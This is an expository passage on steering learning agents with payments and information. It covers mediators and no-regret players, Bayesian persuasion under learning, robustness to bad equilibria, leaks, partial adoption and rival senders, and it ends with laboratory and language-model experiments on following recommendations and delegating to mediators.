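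Their method pays players a small bonus for taking the target action and compensates them when others deviate, so the target is the best action whatever the others do. In the Suits game, a mediator could pay everyone who wears A a bonus of 0.1, plus 1 − 2y whenever the share y wearing A is below one half. Wearing A is then always at least 0.1 better than wearing B. If people's average regret over 10,000 days is 0.01, they can wear B on at most 10 percent of days. Once most people wear A, the mediator pays only the bonus.

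A smaller bonus costs less but allows more deviations. If average regret falls as T^(−1/2), a bonus of T^(−1/4) balances the two, so the average payment and the share of deviations both fall as T^(−1/4). Zhang, Farina and colleagues obtain this rate for games in which each player makes one choice per round. If a round has several moves and the mediator sees only the moves actually made, the mediator needs to make larger payments in some rounds as the horizon grows, and their method converges more slowly, at T^(−1/8).

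Payments alone can't steer players to every equilibrium. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a game in which the only optimal equilibrium is mixed, and prove that no mediator can steer players to it without giving advice. With advice, following the advice becomes a single strategy that the mediator can reward. The mediator can then steer players to any Bayes correlated equilibrium, with the same average payments as before.

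*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither information alone nor information with vanishing average payments can always steer two players to the sender's target. This seems to contradict the previous conclusion, but the sender here may target any pair of actions, even one that is not an equilibrium.

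Their investment game shows why this matters. A player who stays out gets 0, and one who invests alone gets 1. Suppose that if both invest, each gets 2 in a good state and −4 in a bad one, and that the states are equally likely. The sender wants both to invest every time. Each would then lose 1 a round on average and would regret not staying out, so the sender has to pay each player at least 1 a round on average, forever. What the sender reveals can raise this cost but can't lower it. If the sender says nothing about the state, slightly more than 1 a round is enough. If it announces the state, it must pay slightly more than 4 in every bad round, or 2 on average, because the gains in good rounds no longer offset any of the losses in bad ones.

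Information alone can also fail when the target is an equilibrium, because it can make that outcome possible without ruling out others. Yorulmaz and colleagues suggest using information before the repeated game starts to give players a better starting point. This speeds up convergence by a constant factor, but the sender still has to make the payments.

A mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs can learn them by paying the players. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with one agent. Suppose she values A at 0.3 more than B, but the principal (the paper's term for the mediator) doesn't know this. The principal runs its own no-regret algorithm, which chooses payments to minimize her total reward. The two algorithms balance when A and B are equally attractive to her, so the payment for B averages 0.3 more than the payment for A. Simply raising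 the payment for B until she switches wouldn't reliably reveal the gap, because a learner reacts to the whole history of payments. With several agents, the principal uses private signals to study them one at a time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also let the principal keep paying if the outcome is worth the money. They prove that the principal's long-run average payoff approaches that of the best correlated equilibrium with payments, and that the principal can't be guaranteed more against all no-regret learners. The time required grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations. With 100 agents and two actions each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the method is practical only for a few agents.

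### Steering a very large population

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) presents what it describes as the first formulation of steering in mean-field games. The mediator knows neither the agents' payoffs nor how actions move agents between states. Before each round, it sets a payment for each state and action, which it can publish or keep private. The payments may depend on what the whole population does. After the round, the mediator sees the population's distribution and the path of one agent chosen at random. The population can affect agents' payoffs, for example when crowding lowers them, but not how actions move agents between states. The model therefore can't represent a traffic jam that prevents drivers from reaching the next junction.

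Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of days, not only over the whole history. Ordinary no-regret learning isn't enough for their proofs because it lets agents ignore payments for a long time. Suppose everyone in the Suits game has worn B for 1,000 days when the mediator starts to pay for A. Over those days, always wearing A would have earned 1,000 less. If the payments now make A better by 0.1 a day, people could ignore them for another 10,000 days before they had any regret about not wearing A. Some simple learning algorithms have low adaptive regret.

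Under this assumption, the average gap between the population's behaviour and the mediator's best outcome tends to zero, but the average payment may not. Widmer and colleagues compare it with the payment that would make the target an equilibrium by offsetting differences in the agents' own payoffs, and prove that the average excess over this baseline tends to zero. Their costs are per agent, so a payment of 0.1 a day costs 10,000 a day in a population of 100,000.

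| | Agents | Does the mediator know their payoffs? | Target | Average payment in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | A few | Yes | An equilibrium | Tends to zero |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Two | Yes | Any pair of actions | Stays positive in some games |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | A few | No | The best outcome after payments | Positive if worth it |
| Widmer and colleagues | A very large population | No | The mediator's preferred distribution | Tends to no more than the baseline's |

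All four mediators can change the agents' payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether an ordinary player could instead use its own moves to steer learners whose rules belong to a family that includes exponential weights. In a large population, only a large player, such as a delivery company with a fifth of the traffic, has this option.

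### Senders who don't know their receivers

A sender who has information that people want may not need to pay them, but may have to learn how they will interpret it. In the earlier example, action a costs 0 in a good state and 1 in a bad one, and action b always costs 1/3. If the sender recommends a on every good day and on a share α of bad days, the recommendation will persuade someone whose prior probability of a bad state is q only if α ≤ (1 − q)/(2q). The best α is 1/2 for a prior of 50 percent, but only 1/3 for a prior of 60 percent.

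*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) shows how a sender can discover a single receiver's prior. Suppose the sender in the example knows only that q is between 40 and 70 percent. It can recommend a on 41 percent of bad days, which will persuade the receiver if q is below about 55 percent. Her response to the first recommendation halves the range, and ten tests narrow it to about 0.03 of a percentage point. The sender then leaves a small margin for error. Over T periods, its total loss compared with knowing the prior grows only as log² T. Methods that estimate the odds from past frequencies have a loss of at least order √T.

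A receiver who expects to deal with the sender again might give false answers to get better information later. Li and Lin's sender discourages this by waiting before acting on each answer, so a receiver who cares less about the distant future has little to gain from lying. In a large population, the incentive to lie mostly disappears because one person's answer barely affects the sender's estimate. But people may have different priors. If they don't affect each other's costs, the share who obey in each test shows how many have a prior below that test's cutoff.

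Receivers may also have private information. Suppose people in the example have a prior of 50 percent and each consults a review site that reports the state correctly 80 percent of the time, with errors that are independent across people. The partial message that persuaded them 75 percent of the time now persuades them 45 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent who would take a if the sender said nothing. The best message for this situation persuades them 58 percent of the time.

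*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who doesn't know how such an outside source works and sees only the state and whether the receiver acts. In the example, the sender could try messages that imply different chances of a bad state. Everyone takes action a when that chance is at most 1/9, only people with a good review take it between 1/9 and 2/3, and nobody takes it above 2/3. The sender can work out how accurate the site is from where the share of people taking a drops, and from the size of each drop in each state. The paper turns this idea into an algorithm for one receiver with two actions. The algorithm's total loss grows roughly as T^(3/4), and it needs a reasonable number of trials, but computing the final message can take exponential time.

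### Receivers who learn the sender's rule

Receivers may have to learn too, if nobody tells them the sender's rule or they don't trust the published one. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) models a receiver who learns the true state after each round and counts how often each message has accompanied each state. She then acts as if these frequencies were the true odds.

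This is a problem for the sender's best message in the example, which leaves receivers exactly indifferent about taking action a. About half the time, a receiver who has to estimate the odds will be slightly too pessimistic, however long she watches. The sender then gets action a about 37 percent of the time instead of 75. Revealing the state would be better, since it gives 50 percent.

Probine and colleagues bound the sender's loss after k rounds. The bound falls as 1/√k, and is smaller when there are fewer messages and when each message leaves receivers further from indifference. If the sender recommends action a on 40 percent of bad days, informed receivers take it 70 percent of the time, and the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 after about 6,300 rounds. Recommending it on only 20 percent of bad days reduces how often they take it to 60 percent, but 300 rounds are then enough for the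 same guarantee. A sender who expects a short relationship should therefore use a more truthful rule than the one in the standard theory.

A sender can also exploit how receivers learn. Suppose receivers follow whichever response to a message has the better total record. For 100 days the sender recommends a only on good days, so obeying saves 1/3 each time and builds a lead of about 17 over 50 recommendations. The sender then recommends a every day. Obeying now loses 1/6 a day on average, but its total stays ahead for another 100 days. Over the 200 days receivers take a 75 percent of the time, as they would under the best published rule, without the sender committing to anything.

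Here the sender gains no more than it could by committing, but in some games it can gain more. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a principal can earn more from learners of this type than from a player who always makes the best reply. This works because the receivers' old successes outweigh their recent losses, so they keep obeying for a while after the sender changes its rule. Receivers with low adaptive regret would stop obeying soon after the change.

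## Checking a signal against bad equilibria, leaks and rival senders

An obedience constraint guarantees only that following a message is one equilibrium. A designer who checks only this constraint also assumes that agents will choose that equilibrium, that they will all hear the message, that they won't share their messages with each other and that no one else is sending them messages. Even a correctly computed design can fail if any of these assumptions is false, or if people give a public message too much weight.

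### Agents may settle on a worse equilibrium

Suppose a regulator tests a bank whose strength θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2. Many small investors then decide whether to invest in it. The bank survives if the share who invest, A, is greater than 1 − θ. A bank with θ at or below 0 always fails, one with θ above 1 always survives, and any other needs enough investors. Investing costs 0.8 and returns 1 if the bank survives. This is a regime-change game, in which a bank, a currency peg or a government falls if too many people turn against it. Apart from the cost, the set-up comes from *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025).

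If the regulator trusts investors to follow her lead, she should announce only whether θ is above 0. Everyone then invests after a pass, and every bank that can be saved survives. But the same announcement also permits an equilibrium in which everyone stays out. An investor who expects the others to stay out gives a bank that passed a one-half chance of surviving, because it will survive only if θ is above 1. She needs a probability of at least 0.8 to invest, so she stays out too, and every bank with a strength of 1 or less fails.

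A cautious regulator judges each policy by its worst equilibrium. If investors know only the grade, a pass must be enough to make an investor invest even if they expect no one else to. At least 80 percent of the banks that pass must then have a strength above 1, so the pass mark is 0.75.

Private messages can save weaker banks. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies games with two actions in which each person who takes the "high" action makes it more attractive to the rest. The paper replaces the obedience constraint with a stricter one called sequential obedience. In this constraint, the sender hypothetically recommends investing to one person at a time, in a random order. Each person must be willing to invest without knowing her place in the order, even if only those asked before her invest.

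In a large population of identical investors, her place is equally likely to be anywhere, so she believes a bank of strength θ between 0 and 1 has enough investors ahead of her with probability θ. She is willing to invest if the average strength of the recommended banks, counting any strength above 1 as 1, is at least 0.8. A pass mark as low as about 0.14 meets this condition.

| What investors learn | Equilibrium | Strength needed to survive | Chance that the bank survives |
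|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Best | 0 | 67% |
| Designed private messages | Worst | 0.14 | 62% |
| Pass or fail | Worst | 0.75 | 42% |
| The exact strength | Worst | 1 | 33% |

The order is imaginary, since everyone gets a message at the same time. For a finite number of players, Morris and colleagues produce the required beliefs with numbered messages. The sender draws a whole number from a wide, nearly flat distribution and adds each player's place in the order to get that player's message. Players with the lowest numbers are almost sure that investing is the better choice whatever the others do. Players with the next number expect those with lower numbers to invest, so they invest too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number.

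Designing for the worst case also changes what the sender recommends. In an example from Morris and colleagues, two investors face costs of 7 and 8. Each earns 3 if the other also invests, plus 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. The best design for the best case always tells the low-cost investor to invest, and tells the other to invest in every good state and four fifths of bad ones, so 1.9 people invest on average. But under these messages, neither investor ever investing is also an equilibrium. The best design for the worst case has both invest in every good state and just under half of bad ones, and neither invest otherwise, for an average of almost 1.5. Morris and colleagues prove that such all-or-nothing outcomes are optimal if the players' payoffs aren't too unequal and the sender doesn't prefer partial participation.

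Investors often have private information. If each sees the bank's strength with a small independent error, they are playing a global game, which typically has only one equilibrium. An investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff for investing can't tell how it ranks among the others' readings, so she thinks the share who invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a cost of 0.8, the bank then survives if its strength is above 0.8.

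That argument requires people to reason through many steps about what others think. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) report in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that one laboratory study found only limited support for this way of selecting an equilibrium, and that models of people who reason only a few steps often fitted better in another study. The same doubt applies to numbered messages, because people with high numbers have to trust a long chain of reasoning.

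Inostroza and Pavan study a regulator who can make only public announcements about a bank to investors with private information. They prove that she loses nothing by using policies after which all investors act alike. After a pass, each investor knows that the others will invest but not why. Some may think the bank is safe by itself, while others invest because they expect everyone else to. Publishing the bank's exact strength would remove this uncertainty, which helps the regulator. Announcing only a pass or fail is enough if stronger banks consistently make higher private signals relatively more likely. A regulator who only wants to minimise bank failures may do better by giving a fail to some banks that are stronger than others that pass.

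When private readings are less orderly, it can help for the regulator to disclose more than a pass. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, investing costs about 0.52 and each investor privately sees "high" or "low", with odds that vary irregularly with the bank's strength, θ. If the regulator announces only a pass, given to every bank with θ above 0, both groups think there is a 50 percent chance that the bank can survive alone, so in the worst equilibrium they all stay out. Suppose the regulator also says whether θ is close to 1 (between 5/6 and 7/6). If it isn't, investors who saw "high" raise their estimate to 8/15, or 53 percent, and invest whatever the others do. Their support is enough to persuade those who saw "low". If θ is close to 1, those who saw "low" are the confident group, and their investment persuades the others. In both cases, every bank with θ above 0 survives.

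A sender who can speak repeatedly may be able to avoid the trade-off. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study coordination games that unfold over time. Their designer stays silent while players take her preferred action and releases inconclusive public information if they start to switch away from it. They show that this policy makes the best implementable equilibrium the only equilibrium, and that the designer never wants to abandon it.

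Visible emergency measures are riskier, because people may read them as a sign of fear. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a policymaker who can pay to make an attack less attractive. The model has many equilibria, with different levels of intervention. If people already have precise information about the regime, equilibria with stronger intervention are never better for the policymaker and are worse at some levels of regime strength.

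This kind of failure is visible when the same message precedes a rush to invest on one occasion and a run on another. A designer can test for it in advance by assuming that everyone takes the bad action, then letting agents switch whenever they would benefit. In the games that Morris and colleagues study, this process ends at the worst equilibrium. If it ends short of the intended outcome, the design needs stronger evidence behind its recommendations.

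### Agents may overreact to what is public

People can also misuse a signal when there is only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study agents who want to match an unknown state θ and also one another. Let α be the precision of a public signal y and β the precision of each agent's private signal x, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Assume that the errors are independent and that agents know nothing else about θ. An agent who gives weight r to matching the others, with r below 1, chooses

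a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[ā]

where ā is the average action and both expectations are hers.

1. Her best estimate of the state is E[θ] = (αy + βx)/(α + β).

2. Suppose that everyone puts weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on their own. Private errors average out, so ā = wy + (1 − w)θ.

3. Substituting this into her choice gives a = rwy + (1 − rw)E[θ]. The weight on x is therefore (1 − rw)β/(α + β), which must equal 1 − w.

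4. Solving for w gives

w = α/(α + β(1 − r))

With α = β = 1, an agent who doesn't care about matching (r = 0) puts a weight of ½ on the public signal, as accuracy requires. With r = 0.8, the weight is 1/1.2, or 83 percent. She gives the public signal more weight than its accuracy deserves because it also helps her predict what the others will do. The average action therefore contains 83 percent of any error in the public signal, instead of 50 percent. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds the same pattern in a broader class of economies, where a motive to match others makes behaviour more sensitive to public information and the aggregate more volatile. On a road, where people want to avoid one another, r is negative and the weight falls, reaching one third at r = −1.

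In Morris and Shin's model, society gains nothing from matching itself, so its loss is the average squared distance between actions and the state:

L = w²/α + (1 − w)²/β

For β = 1 and r = 0.8, the loss changes as follows.

| Public precision α | Weight on the public signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 38% | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.23 |

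A poor public signal is worse than none here, because it leads people to rely less on better private information. Morris and Shin conclude that more public information always helps when people have no socially valuable private information, but can help or hurt when they do.

Svensson's reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2005), argues that the model supports transparency except in very special circumstances, though many readers had taken it as an argument against transparency. Differentiating the loss shows that a little more public precision does harm only if α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r). The right side is never more than 1/8, so harm requires a public signal less than one eighth as precise as a private one.

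A public signal is better than none if α/β > 2r − 1. This always holds when the public and private signals are equally precise, a case that Svensson calls a conservative benchmark. But the two tests can give different results. With r = 0.8, a public signal between 12 and 60 percent as precise as a private one is worth improving but is still worse than no public signal.

When an agency revises a published figure, analysts can test for overreaction by measuring the share of the original error that passed into average behaviour. A share above α/(α + β) indicates that people were following the figure partly because others were. The agency should then make the figure more accurate, or withhold it until it is accurate enough to be better than publishing nothing.

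### Only some agents may listen

The commuter example from earlier sections can show what happens when a service reaches only part of a population. Suppose a truthful app tells its users whether there has been an accident on the bridge, while everyone else knows only the probability of one.

| Share of commuters with the app | Users' average trip | Other people's average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
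| Almost none | 28.6 minutes | 31 minutes | 31 minutes |
| One in eight | 29.8 | 31 | 30.85 |
| One in four or more | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The app's first users save 2.4 minutes because they can switch roads without crowding each other. As more people get the app, they fill up whichever road it favours, and the advantage disappears once a quarter of commuters have it. A trial with a few hundred drivers would therefore greatly overstate how much time the app could save across a city.

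The overall average is lowest when one commuter in eight has the app. The bridge then carries 47.5 percent of commuters on clear mornings and 35 percent after an accident, which is almost the pattern that the best private messages produce. The sender should tell all users the truth if the audience is smaller, and tell some users less if it is larger.

Zhu and Savla (2020) compute such designs in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*. In their model, a fixed fraction of drivers gets messages and the rest choose routes using only the prior. For parallel roads, they identify a class of private policies for which the lowest achievable total travel time never rises as more drivers get messages. The truthful app lacks this property because it sends the same message however many people use it.

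In a more complicated network, an app can make its users worse off than they were before they had it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018) call this the informational Braess paradox, after an example in which a new road slows everyone down. Suppose two routes cross a town. Each has a narrow section that takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, and a wide section that always takes 20 minutes. The narrow section comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 10 + 20 = 30 minutes.

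Now an app reveals an instant shortcut that joins the two narrow sections. If a share s of drivers has the app, they all use both narrow sections, and each section carries (1 + s)/2 of the traffic. A user's trip takes 20(1 + s) minutes, while other drivers need 30 + 10s. With s = 0.6, users take 32 minutes and the others 36. Users took only 30 minutes before the app, but any user who ignored the shortcut now would take longer than 32. If everyone has the app, every trip takes 40 minutes.

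For trips between one start and one destination, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox can't occur if the network is a chain of parts and, within each part, every route has a road that no other route uses. In any other network, some travel-time functions will produce the paradox. The bridge and tunnel network meets this condition, but the town with the shortcut doesn't. If a network doesn't meet it, the designer should recalculate users' travel times at several levels of adoption, and may have to avoid showing the shortcut on some users' phones.

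In a running system, a large gap between users and other people suggests that the signal reaches too few people to change the flow much. If the gap is close to zero, telling more people the same thing will bring little benefit.

### Receivers may share private messages

Private recommendations can stop working if people compare them. In the El Farol bar game, someone who hears "stay" and then phones a friend who heard "go" will go to the bar too. If everyone compared messages, the effect would be the same as a public announcement, and the average cost would rise from 2/3 back to 1.

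The commuters would need to share more messages to undo their service, because the best private scheme draws each user's message independently. A group of 400 users who pooled their messages could tell clear mornings from accident mornings about 99 percent of the time. If everyone saw the result, the average trip would return from 30.82 to 31 minutes, so in this example a complete leak would leave the city no worse off than if it had told the truth.

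A leak does more damage in the bank example. Morris and colleagues consider a sender who fears both the worst equilibrium and the worst pattern of sharing among receivers. They prove that she can do no better than make a public announcement. Sharing might reveal every message to everyone, so private messages can't guarantee more than public ones, and a public announcement leaves nothing to share. The proof also assumes that participation is more attractive when others participate, which ensures that further coordination among receivers can't make the worst equilibrium worse. For the bank, the pass mark rises from 0.14 to 0.75, and the chance of survival falls from 62 percent to 42 percent.

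A sender who knows who talks to whom can plan for leaks less drastically. Zhang describes work by Galperti and Perego in which receivers see everything the people connected to them see. The sender's problem is then equivalent to sending messages directly to everyone through a suitably altered network. Most research of this kind assumes that people pass on information automatically and that the sender knows the network, but both assumptions are doubtful for a large population.

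If well-connected people disobey a particular recommendation more often than isolated people do, they are probably comparing messages. The designer can then recompute the scheme, treating each group of friends as a single receiver. If the sharing is too widespread for that, she should choose the best public message.

### Other senders may compete

Whether rival senders make each other more truthful depends on how receivers listen to them. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a policymaker is considering a policy that is equally likely to help or to harm. Two experts will learn which it is. Each has a small independent chance ε of sharing the policymaker's aims, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whether it helps or harms. Both commit to a disclosure rule in advance.

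If the policymaker hears both experts, there is an equilibrium in which a biased expert always recommends the policy. In that equilibrium, she avoids a harmful policy only if at least one expert shares her aims, and with ε = 10 percent she makes the right decision about 60 percent of the time. If she instead compares the two rules and then listens to only one expert, she makes the right decision every time, in every equilibrium and however small ε is. Each expert wants to be chosen because the other might share her aims, so they compete by offering more informative rules until both reveal everything that matters to her.

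The result fails when ε is exactly zero. Neither expert then minds if the policymaker chooses the other, so they have no reason to compete, and both can recommend the policy regardless of the facts. Two news services with the same owner or advertisers might not discipline each other either.

According to Gradwohl and colleagues, Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that adding senders can't reduce the amount of information revealed to receivers who hear every sender. Li and Norman later showed that this result can fail if any one of its assumptions doesn't hold. In Au and Kawai's model, senders compete for a receiver who will deal with only one of them, and each reveals more as the number of senders grows.

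These results concern a single receiver. In a population, extra information can change what people expect of each other, which may be harmful. If a newspaper publishes the exact strength of each bank, investors are better informed, but the chance of survival in the worst equilibrium falls to 33 percent, from 42 percent with the regulator's pass or fail grade. A rival sender can also disrupt coordination without revealing any information. In the Suits game, a public coin works because everyone knows which announcement the others will follow. If two companies announce different fashions, people have to guess which one the others will follow.

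Competition between senders may reveal nothing if people take messages at face value. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model a government and an opposition leader who both know how strong the government is. Each can pay to shift citizens' private readings of that strength, the government upwards and the opposition downwards, and citizens don't allow for this. When the government is on the brink of collapse, it spends nothing on propaganda because surviving is worth almost nothing to it, while the opposition still gains from bringing it down. Citizens' readings are therefore too low on average. Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge that assuming naive citizens may overstate the power of propaganda.

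A sender has an effective rival if responses to an unchanged message shift whenever another source publishes. Before relying on withheld information, a designer should list who else could reveal it and check whether they would gain from doing so. If someone would, she should plan for the outcome under full disclosure. A later section covers the policy question of whether to make senders compete.

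### A checklist

| Possible failure | Test before launch | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A worse equilibrium | Start with everyone taking the bad action and let agents switch when it pays | Put stronger evidence behind each recommendation, or use messages that satisfy sequential obedience |
| Overreaction | Compare public precision with private precision, given how much people want to match each other | Improve the signal or withhold it |
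| Partial listening | Recalculate the flow and users' costs at several levels of adoption | Redesign the messages for the actual audience |
| Leaks | Work out what people would do if friends pooled their messages | Treat groups of friends as single receivers, or use a public message |
| Rival senders | List who could reveal what the design hides, and whether they would gain | Choose a design that still works under full disclosure |

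## Testing whether people and AI agents follow the signal

The designs so far assume that agents do what the obedience constraints predict. An experimenter can check this by giving people or programs a recommendation and recording what they do, but agents may comply either because doing so is in their interest or because they habitually follow on-screen suggestions. Refusing may also be sensible for an agent who expects the others to refuse.

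The game of chicken from the first section shows how this happens. The device picks with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", so a player who hears "insist" knows that her partner heard "yield". If the partner obeys with probability k, insisting earns 7k on average and yielding earns 6k + 2(1 − k). Insisting is better only if k is above 2/3, so a player who expects a lower k should disobey, even though the device satisfies every obedience constraint.

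Raw compliance rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the Nash equilibrium where both players randomise, each yields two thirds of the time, which is how often the device recommends yielding. A player who ignored the device and played this equilibrium would still match her recommendation in 5/9 of rounds, or about 56 percent.

A good test changes one thing at a time. Some subjects should play without recommendations, to show what they would do anyway. Some should get recommendations that aren't worth following, because anyone who still follows them is acting from habit. Others should play against programs that always follow their recommendations, which removes any doubt about what the partner will do.

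### People in the laboratory

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) privately recommended actions to subjects in a hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as chicken. The recommendations came from a correlated equilibrium with payoffs that no lottery over Nash equilibria could give. Subjects were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations when they played other people, but they did follow them when they played programs that always obeyed, and the correlated equilibrium then appeared.

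In a control treatment, Cason and Sharma had subjects play with programs whose earnings went to other people. Subjects still followed the recommendations, so concern for the partner doesn't explain why they refused recommendations when playing with people. Cason and Sharma attribute those refusals to players' uncertainty about what their human partners would do.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had subjects play chicken with private recommendations drawn from a known distribution, and varied the quality of the recommendations. Three of the distributions were a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than Nash play, a correlated equilibrium with lower payoffs, and a lottery over Nash equilibria. The fourth offered high payoffs but was not an equilibrium, so a player could gain by disobeying.

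A correlated equilibrium can make both players worse off. In the chicken game above, suppose a device recommends "both insist" a fifth of the time and each of the two lopsided outcomes two fifths of the time. A player who hears "insist" thinks there is a 1/3 chance that her partner heard the same. Insisting and yielding then both earn an average of 4⅔, so she has no reason to disobey. A player who hears "yield" knows that her partner heard "insist", so she yields. But each player averages 3.6, compared with 4⅔ when both randomise.

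Without recommendations, Duffy and Feltovich's subjects played very close to the randomised Nash equilibrium. With recommendations, they followed only when the advice came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. This is good evidence that they weren't following out of habit, since they would then have followed the bad advice too. It also means that satisfying the obedience constraints wasn't enough to make people follow. Ignoring the recommendations is always another equilibrium, and subjects seem to have chosen it when following would have earned them less.

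Economists call a random public signal that doesn't affect payoffs a sunspot. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2019) tested such signals in a coordination game where players do best by choosing the same number. Any number can be an equilibrium, and the middle of the range is the safest choice for someone who can't predict her partner. Salient public signals drew people away from the middle, as the theory allows.

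Fehr and colleagues found that highly correlated private signals could influence choices even though following them is not an equilibrium. Suppose each player sees either 0 or 100, the two signals agree 90 percent of the time, and a player's loss is the squared distance from her partner's number. A player who sees 100 and expects her partner to copy his signal should choose 90, the average of what he will do. If he reasons the same way, she should choose 82, and repeating the argument brings both of them to 50. People in this experiment followed a signal they had reason to disregard, unlike those in Duffy and Feltovich's. The results may differ because each further step of the argument changes the best choice only a little, so players lose little by stopping early.

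Zhu and Savla, whose work on partial participation is in the previous section, also tested route advice in a laboratory. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), 33 people each made 100 route choices on a computer. In each round, a participant saw the distribution of travel times on each route, a recommendation that satisfied the obedience constraints, and a rating based on earlier reviews of the advice. After choosing, she saw the actual travel times and reviewed the recommendation.

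People were much more likely to follow the advice when the rating was high. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and participants followed the advice very often. But they took part one at a time, so their route choices didn't slow each other down and they didn't have to guess whether other drivers would follow the advice. The experiment shows that experience can build trust in good advice, but it doesn't test the doubt about other people that stopped Cason and Sharma's subjects from following.

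### Language models that can delegate

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but everyone loses if they all do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would hand such decisions to a mediator. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, which makes it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer.

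Recommendations can't help in these games. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so no recommendation to cooperate can satisfy an obedience constraint.

A mediator who acts for those who delegate can do more. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 if the partner delegates, while the two choices earn the same if the partner doesn't. An agent who expects her partner to refuse therefore has no reason to refuse herself, so a refusal suggests a mistake rather than distrust.

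The models first proposed mediators and voted on them. They then played knowing exactly what the winning mediator would do in each case.

| Average payoff | Everyone selfish | No mediator | With a mediator | Everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 10 |

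Scores with a mediator varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.85 and 0.87. GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

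GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the newest models in the test from late 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about later systems. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times per game, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. In their simulation of users gradually switching to the models that earned most, average payoffs with a mediator rose to the fully cooperative level.

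The comparison game, a stag hunt, is closer to the problems in earlier sections, because hunting the stag is worthwhile if the others do it too. A mediator raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.71, out of a possible 5, so part of the models' difficulty without one was coordination rather than selfishness.

### Language models that read public reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when public reports are unreliable. In their stag hunt, hunting stag yields 4 if enough agents join and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 2. Each group had two, three or five copies of one model. The copies reported in turn, and each could read all earlier reports. The seven models were DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

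The experimenters' software reversed the choices of some agents, both in the public transcript and in the game itself. It also had the same model write a reason for the reversed choice. The other agents didn't know this was happening.

With five agents, a threshold of three hunters and one corrupted agent, the group succeeded in 97 percent of rounds. With four corrupted agents, it succeeded in 12 percent. The agents' original choices, before the software reversed any of them, would have reached the threshold in 78 percent of those rounds, so the drop in success does not mean that the agents had stopped cooperating.

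Most of the collapse was mechanical. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one hunter is left and the hunt fails. The few successes with four corrupted agents came from rounds in which some of them had chosen hare and the software changed their choice to stag. A test of compliance should therefore separately record the message, the agent's choice, the action carried out and the final result.

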